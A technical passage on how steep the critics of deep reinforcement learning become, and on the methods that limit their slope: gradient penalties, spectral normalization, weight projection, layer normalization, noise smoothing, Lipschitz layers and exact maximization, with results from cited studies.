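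One can defend the inequality with $L$ on the grounds that it remains correct and that the hard systems lack two properties that learning theorems often assume. One is noise in the transitions. The earlier total-variation bound holds for any policy, and without discounting it gives the Q-function a constant of at most $1+HL_P$. With $L_P=40$, this is 4,001 for 100 steps, which is worse than $1.05^{100}\approx 130$. For 1,000 steps it is about 40,000, while $1.05^{1000}$ is about $10^{21}$.

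The rates for fitted Q-iteration also require exploration, meaning data from the whole action set. In the two-system example, the learner could identify its system from one recorded transition with $x\neq0$. The lower bound therefore doesn't contradict those rates. It does count against imitation bounds that assume a moderate $L$ for every policy the learner might return, because in the example that assumption means each expert would also be stable in the other expert's system.

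## How steep are the critics of deep reinforcement learning, and how is steepness limited?

Behaviour cloning does without a critic. Algorithms such as TD3 and SAC, which engineers use to train robots in simulation, depend on one. They alternate between fitting the critic, on targets much like those of fitted Q-iteration, and training a policy network to output actions that the critic rates highly. To improve the policy $\pi_\theta$, the algorithm computes the critic's slope at the policy's current action and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the action moves uphill:

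$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\nabla_aQ(s,a)\big|_{a=\pi_\theta(s)}\big].$$

The policy therefore responds to the slope of the trained network, whatever the slope of the true Q-function is.

### Climbing a false peak

A policy trained by gradient ascent on the critic tends to choose actions that the critic overrates, just as a greedy policy does. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) describes this as overexploiting the critic's errors. Those errors then enter the next regression targets.

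An example with a single state shows how fast a critic can become steep. Every torque earns a reward of 0, so the true Q-function is 0. Torques range from −1 to 1, but the data contain only the torque 0.5. Let the critic be a line through the origin, $Q(a)=wa$, with $w=0.01$ by chance. The greedy torque is 1, where the critic predicts $w$, so the target is $\gamma w$. Matching this target at torque 0.5 requires a slope of $2\gamma w$. With $\gamma=0.99$, the slope nearly doubles in each round and passes 1,000 after 17 rounds, even though every regression fits its data perfectly.

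ReLU critics can behave in the same way because they continue along a linear piece beyond the data. In *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed dataset, *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) found that repeated updates also produce large values at extreme actions, which the policy then chooses. A robot that kept collecting data would try such an action and find that it is bad, but offline training has no new data to correct the mistake.

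A cap on the slope stops the doubling, but it may not help much. Suppose the critic can also shift up and down, and its slope is at most $L$. The greedy torque is 0.5 away from the recorded one, so the critic can overrate it by $L/2$ in comparison. In the worst case this happens in every round, and the false value at the recorded torque settles at

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac L2 = 49.5\,L.$$

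In a task with rewards of up to 1, a critic with $L=1$ can assign a worthless torque half the value of the best possible one. With $L=393{,}216$, the constant from the class with weights between −1 and 1, it can assign that torque a value of up to about 19 million.

*Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Penalty and Constraint Relaxation* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports such a collapse in a simulated two-legged walker. They mixed recordings of an expert with recordings of random actions and trained TD3+BC, a version of TD3 that penalizes the policy for straying from the recorded actions. On a scale where an expert scores about 100, the policy scored 98.8 with 10% random recordings and 14.2 with 30%. The policy had become good before it collapsed. In states that only the random recordings covered, it moved away from the recorded actions, and the critic's slope with respect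 to the action exploded.

### How steep do critics get?

Direct measurements of the constant in the action are scarce. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, measured a related quantity, $M$: how fast the critic's slope in the action changes as the state changes. They trained TD3 on simulated tasks, with the smooth activation SiLU in place of ReLU, and recorded the largest $M$ along test runs. On a lunar lander it was 273 after 100,000 training steps and 1,105 after 500,000. On a two-legged walker it rose from 636 to 1,320 between 200,000 and a million steps. (The numbers depend on the units of state, action and reward, so comparing them across tasks means little.)

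The policy's training signal was correspondingly erratic. On the pendulum, the direction of increasing value reversed from one time step to the next 25% of the time.

Researchers measure weight norms more often. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization*, studied CrossQ, a variant of SAC with batch normalization in the critic. The critic's weights grew during training in every algorithm they compared. The growth was largest in CrossQ, and larger still with more updates per step of new data. Runs that performed badly also tended to have large, fluctuating errors in the predicted values.

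Weight norms can grow without making the critic steeper. In a plain ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 makes the output ten times as steep. With batch normalization after the layer, the same change leaves the function unchanged, because the normalization divides by the standard deviation of the layer's output. The gradient with respect to those weights becomes ten times smaller, however, so the network learns more slowly. In such a critic, weight norms are a better indicator of learning speed than of the Lipschitz constant.

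### A penalty on the slope

Gao and colleagues added a term to the critic's training loss that punishes steep slopes in the action:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\|\nabla_aQ(s,a)\|-1\big)^2\Big].$$

The penalty is zero for slopes below 1. The algorithm applies it at every fifth training step, and it made little difference whether the actions used in the penalty came from the data, the policy or a random draw. Gao and colleagues combined the penalty with a second change that weakens the pull toward recorded actions that the critic rates as poor. The walker's score rose from 14.2 to 104.3 with 30% random recordings, and from 19.6 to 100.2 with 70%. For the hopper with 30% random recordings, plain TD3+BC already scored 112.1, and the changes made no real difference.

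The penalty limits the slope only at the actions it samples, so it does not bound the critic's Lipschitz constant. A peak narrow enough to fall between the samples is not penalized. How strict the threshold of 1 is also depends on the units of action and reward.

A theorem in the paper is meant to show that a bounded slope is reasonable. It assumes that the reward changes by at most $L_r$ per unit of action, and the next action by at most $\ell<1$ per unit of the current one. It then bounds the slope of the true Q-function by $\sqrt N L_r/(1-\gamma\ell)$, where $N$ is the number of action components. The theorem can't be right as stated, because it ignores rewards that depend on the state. If the next state equals the action, the reward equals the state, and the policy always plays 0, then $L_r=0$ and the bound is 0, but the true slope is $\gamma$ because the action earns a reward one step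 later. The bounds that include the slope of the value function with respect to the state don't have this problem.

### Spectral normalization

Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so the product of the norms is 1. Researchers brought it from image generation into reinforcement learning around 2021. *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization* (2021) applied it to critics to train deeper networks, after finding that exploding gradients coincided with poor performance.

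Computing a spectral norm exactly at every update would be slow, so implementations estimate it by power iteration. The method starts with any vector $v$, multiplies it by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, and rescales the result to length 1. Each round turns $v$ toward the direction that $W$ stretches most, and the length of $Wv$ approaches the spectral norm. For example, if $W$ stretches one axis by 3 and the other by 1, and $v$ starts halfway between them, the first estimate is 2.24 and the second is 2.98. The weights change little between updates, so an implementation can keep $v$ and do a single round each time. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so the normalized matrix can have a norm slightly above 1.

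Normalizing every layer of a ReLU critic gives a constant of about 1 in the whole input, and therefore also in the action. This can be far too small. Lee and colleagues compared an ordinary critic with a spectrally normalized one and with a critic whose loss contains $\lambda\|\nabla_aQ\|^2$, a penalty that punishes gentle slopes too:

| Critic | Return, lander | Return, walker | Largest $M$, lander | Largest $M$, walker |
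|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 228 | 4,834 | 990 | 1,923 |
| Gradient penalty | 202 | 5,011 | 882 | 1,090 |
| Spectral normalization | −970 | 14 | 0.1 | not reported |

The spectrally normalized critic was so flat that the policy learned nothing. The walker has six motors with commands between −1 and 1, so no two actions are more than 4.9 apart. The values that a critic with Lipschitz constant 1 assigns to two actions in the same state therefore differ by at most 4.9, in a task where good policies collect thousands. A strong enough gradient penalty had the same effect, and with $\lambda=10$ the walker's return fell to 484.

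One way around this is to normalize only some layers. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) usually normalized just one, and only when its norm exceeded 1. The other layers are unconstrained, so the steepness of the whole critic is not capped. These experiments used DQN, which chooses from a short list of actions, so the relevant Lipschitz constant was the one in the state. This is also true of *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), where the critic predicts the value of a state alone. Spectral normalization hurt its results when many simulators ran in parallel, which the paper attributes to a constant of 1 being too strict in that setting.

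### Weight projection in current algorithms

Current algorithms mostly use a looser constraint. After every update, they rescale each unit's vector of incoming weights to length 1. Palenicek and colleagues did this for CrossQ and could then make ten updates per step of new data without the instability. On 15 simulated tasks, the modified algorithm was competitive with a more complicated method that periodically resets its networks, although it did worse on two. *XQC* (2025) also combines batch normalization with this projection. *FlashSAC* (2026), designed for training with many simulators at once, adds limits on the features, and *PolicyIK* (2026) adapts it to train on physical robot arms.

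The projection bounds the spectral norm only loosely, since a matrix with 256 rows of length 1 can have a spectral norm anywhere from 1 to 16. For a plain ReLU critic with two hidden layers of 256 units, the bound on the Lipschitz constant in the action is therefore $16\times16\times1=256$. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *WarpSAC* to explain why the projection might suppress false values at unseen actions. This explains FlashSAC only partially, because its critic also contains normalization layers, which can be steep where the features are small.

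FlashSAC's critic also predicts a probability distribution over a fixed list of values between a minimum and a maximum, so the distribution's average must stay within that range. This limits the height of a false peak but not its slope, as with the capped ramps that approach a step.

Wu and colleagues tested the projection on tasks from eight benchmark families. It helped when the data were narrow, but made the values harder to fit when thousands of simulated robots supplied varied data. They therefore use it for small-scale training and turn it off for large-scale training. Their algorithm beat FlashSAC's average learning curve by 4.5% in small-scale training and 23.1% in large-scale training, and raised a humanoid's success at carrying a box from 19.8% to 96.4%. The comparison doesn't isolate the projection, because the large-scale version also uses one critic instead of two and samples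 recent data more often. The pattern still makes sense, because when the data contain nearly every action the policy might take, there are few places left for a false peak, and capping the slope only reduces accuracy.

TD3 takes the smaller of two critics' predictions. This removes most narrow false peaks without making either network less steep, because two networks seldom have such a peak in the same place.

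### Layer normalization

If a critic applies layer normalization before its last ReLU, the features $\psi(s,a)$ have a fixed maximum length whatever the input is. The output is a weighted sum of them, so

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top\mathrm{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\|.$$

With 256 features, and before any learned rescaling, the length of $\psi$ is at most 16, so no prediction can exceed $16\|w\|$. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) used this bound to keep values from exploding at actions outside the data. In its illustration, adding layer normalization stopped a small ReLU network from extrapolating without limit. *WOMBET* (2026) relies on the same bound when transferring experience from one robot task to another.

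In the one-torque example, the doubling would stop when the prediction reached the bound. But the bound rises if $\|w\|$ grows, and it doesn't limit the slope, which can still be very large, as in the earlier example with features $(a,0)$. So although layer normalization often makes training more stable, it doesn't guarantee the condition that the learning theorems need.

### Averaging over nearby actions

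TD3 introduced target smoothing in 2018. When it computes a regression target, it adds random noise to the policy's next action, usually with a standard deviation of 0.2 for actions between −1 and 1. Suppose the critic has a false peak of height 1 and half-width 0.01 centered on the policy's next action. The noise reduces the error that enters the target from 1 to about 0.02 on average.

The noise flattens real peaks too. If the value falls with slope 5 on both sides of the best torque, averaging over the noise lowers the peak by about 0.8. The noise doesn't change the critic's own Lipschitz constant, and the policy still follows the gradient of the unsmoothed critic.

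Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, also smooth the function that the policy climbs. For a critic $Q$, the smoothed value at action $a$ is the average of $Q(s,a+\sigma z)$ over Gaussian noise $z$. Its slope is

$$\nabla_a\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[Q(s,a+\sigma z)\big]=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[Q(s,a+\sigma z)\,z\big],$$

which one can estimate from values of the critic alone, without ever differentiating it. If the critic stays between $-B$ and $B$, this slope is at most about $0.8B/\sigma$, even if the critic itself has jumps. With $B=100$ and $\sigma=0.2$ the bound is 400.

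Na and Lee illustrate the need for this with a task in which only torques close to 0.5 earn a reward. The true Q-function has slope zero almost everywhere, but an ordinary algorithm learned a critic with irregular slopes there. If the rewarded interval runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and the policy's torque is 0, an exact critic would have slope 0 and give the policy no direction. The smoothed slope is 0.11 and points toward the reward.

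Na and Lee propose a Bellman equation in which the noise enters only from the next step on. If the immediate reward jumps as the action changes, their Q-function jumps too, so no Lipschitz critic can match it exactly. Their algorithm was competitive on standard tasks and did better in most versions where they made the reward discrete.

### Architectures with a built-in bound

One can also choose layers that satisfy a Lipschitz bound for every setting of their parameters. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use three kinds: spectrally normalized layers, orthogonal layers, whose matrices have spectral norm exactly 1, and sandwich layers. A sandwich layer computes

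$$h_{\text{out}}=\sqrt2\,A^\top\Psi\,\mathrm{relu}\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Bh+b\big),\qquad AA^\top+BB^\top=I,$$

where $\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. The condition ties the matrices on either side of the ReLU to each other, and the layer as a whole has constant at most 1.

This avoids the limitation in the theorem that no ReLU network can equal $|a|$ if all its weight matrices have norm at most 1. Let $B$ be the column $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, let every entry of the two-by-two matrix $A$ be ½, and omit $\Psi$ and $b$. The layer maps $a$ to $(|a|,|a|)/\sqrt2$, and an output row $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ gives $|a|$. The certified bound is 1, while the weight-norm bound is 2.

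Wei and colleagues use these networks to learn a policy together with a Lyapunov function, rather than a critic. A Lyapunov function is positive away from a resting point and decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the system is stable. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by 0.01 gives another one, so a cap on its slope restricts little. But the scale of a Q-function is fixed by the rewards. An engineer could shrink the rewards until the Q-function's slope is below the cap, but would first have to know how steep the Q-function is.

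A critic needs a Lipschitz bound only in the action, so a designer can leave the state columns of a ReLU critic's first weight matrix unconstrained. This restricts the critic less than a Lipschitz bound on the whole input would.

### Smooth critics and smooth policies

Engineers often want a different Lipschitz property, which is that the policy's action changes little when the state changes little. A policy without it makes motors jitter, which wastes energy and wears out the machine. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies spectral normalization to the policy network of a walking humanoid and sets the network's Lipschitz constant with an adjustable factor in the last layer.

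A critic that is Lipschitz in the action doesn't guarantee such a policy. For example, if the critic is the earlier function $\operatorname{sign}(s)\cdot a$ and torques range from −1 to 1, the greedy policy jumps from −1 to 1 at $s=0$.

Lee and colleagues use the critic's second derivatives to bound how fast the greedy policy can change with the state. At the best action, the critic's slope in the action is zero. If the state moves by a small distance $\Delta$, the slope at the old action becomes at most $M\Delta$, where $M$ bounds how fast the slope changes with the state. If the critic curves downward so that its slope falls by at least $\mu$ per unit of action, the peak moves by at most $M\Delta/\mu$. The greedy policy's Lipschitz constant in the state is therefore at most $M/\mu$. Flattening the critic reduces $\mu$ as well as $M$, and the best action of a nearly flat critic can move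 a long way. Lee and colleagues use SiLU because the argument needs second derivatives, and a ReLU critic has zero curvature inside every linear region.

Their method, PAVE, adds three terms to the critic's loss. Two keep the critic's slope in the action similar at neighbouring states, and the third encourages it to curve downward in the action. PAVE made the actions smoother than plain TD3 did in all six tasks. It raised the return on the walker from 4,834 to 5,563, but the return on a reaching task was slightly lower. The curvature term mattered most. In a separate run on the walker, the other two terms together made the actions less smooth than with no penalty. Even with PAVE, the critic curved downward in every action direction in only 64% of the walker's states, up from 14%, so $M/\mu$ is a guide to the policy's Lipschitz constant but doesn't bound it everywhere.

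### Differences too small to learn

The true Q-function can also be nearly flat, and then the critic has trouble seeing which action is better. This happens when a controller acts very often. Let each step last $\delta$ seconds, and suppose the reward per second and the velocity of the state are Lipschitz in the action with constants $L_r$ and $L_f$. If the value function has constant $L_V$ in the state, a change in one action lasts only $\delta$ seconds, so the Q-function's constant in the action is about

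$$\delta\,(L_r+L_fL_V).$$

As $\delta$ goes to zero, the Q-function approaches the value of the state, which doesn't depend on the action. Corentin Tallec, Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier pointed this out in 2019 and proposed learning the state's value separately from the advantage, the difference that the action makes. They divided the advantage by $\delta$ so that it doesn't vanish.

Suppose the Lipschitz constant in the action is 5 at 20 steps per second. At 1,000 steps per second it is 0.1, so two torques one unit apart differ in value by at most 0.1, while the values themselves may still be around 100. If the critic's statistical error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, ranking the two torques as reliably as before takes 2,500 times as many transitions. The robot produces transitions 50 times as fast, so it needs 50 times as much robot time, and more in practice because successive transitions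 are so similar. The Lipschitz condition holds easily here but doesn't help the critic rank the actions. The cap on the critic's slope has to shrink with the time step, or it allows false slopes 50 times as steep as the true one.

A similar problem arises in residual reinforcement learning, where a policy adds small adjustments to the actions of an existing controller and the critic has to detect their effect among much larger inputs. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), learning nearly failed on two tasks when the critic had no normalization. Normalizing the policy instead didn't help, and normalizing both was no better than normalizing the critic alone.

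Another option is to train the critic's slope directly. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* includes the slope in the action in the regression target and computes it with a learned model of the system. Errors in the policy's gradient are then at most a constant times the errors in the critic's slope. The paper proves that the updates converge if $\gamma\kappa<1$, where $\kappa$ combines the sensitivities of the system and the policy. As before, the discount must offset the expansion, so if the physics makes $\kappa$ large, only a smaller $\gamma$ can satisfy the condition.

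The penalty that Huang and colleagues put on high-order derivatives also helps make the critic's slope accurate, because ripples that barely change the value can change the slope a lot only if their second derivative is large. In the simplest case, if the critic's value is off by at most $\varepsilon$ and the second derivative of the error is at most $G$, then the slope is off by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon G}$ away from the edges of the action set. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$ and $G=1$, that bound is 0.02.

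### Finding the exact best action

A policy that climbs the slope can get stuck on a low peak. For a ReLU critic one can instead compute the best action exactly, because the network consists of flat pieces. *CAQL*, a method from 2019, writes the problem as a mixed-integer program. Let a unit receive $z$, with known limits $\ell<0<u$, and output $y=\max(0,z)$. Introduce a variable $\zeta$ that must be 0 or 1, and require

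$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,\zeta,\qquad y\le z-\ell(1-\zeta).$$

If $\zeta=1$, the second and fourth conditions force $y=z$. If $\zeta=0$, the first and third force $y=0$. Everything else in the network is linear, so with the state fixed, a standard solver can maximize the output over the actions. For the earlier network $\max(0,s+a)+\max(0,s-a)$ at $s=0.5$, with $a$ between −1 and 1, the best value is 1 with both units on. With only one on, it is 1.5, at $a=1$ or $a=-1$, and the solver returns one of these two actions.

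The solver may need time exponential in the number of units. It works faster when the limits $\ell$ and $u$ are tight. These limits are computed from the action range and the weights, using the same layer-by-layer arithmetic as the weight-norm bound, so a critic with small norms is also easier to maximize. The experiments used small networks, short episodes and often narrowed action ranges. Early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate, the solver can also stop before reaching the exact maximum. On one humanoid task, this cut the median solving time by 80% without lowering the average return.

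On the hopper with its full action range, *CAQL* with exact maximization averaged a return of 460, against 428 with gradient ascent and 396 for TD3, although the standard deviations were well over 100. On the humanoid with the wider of two action ranges, exact maximization got 460 and gradient ascent got 623. The paper's explanation is that the small network couldn't represent the Q-function accurately there, so the critic's exact maximum was the wrong thing to look for. An exact solver can find false peaks that are so narrow that gradient ascent would probably miss them.
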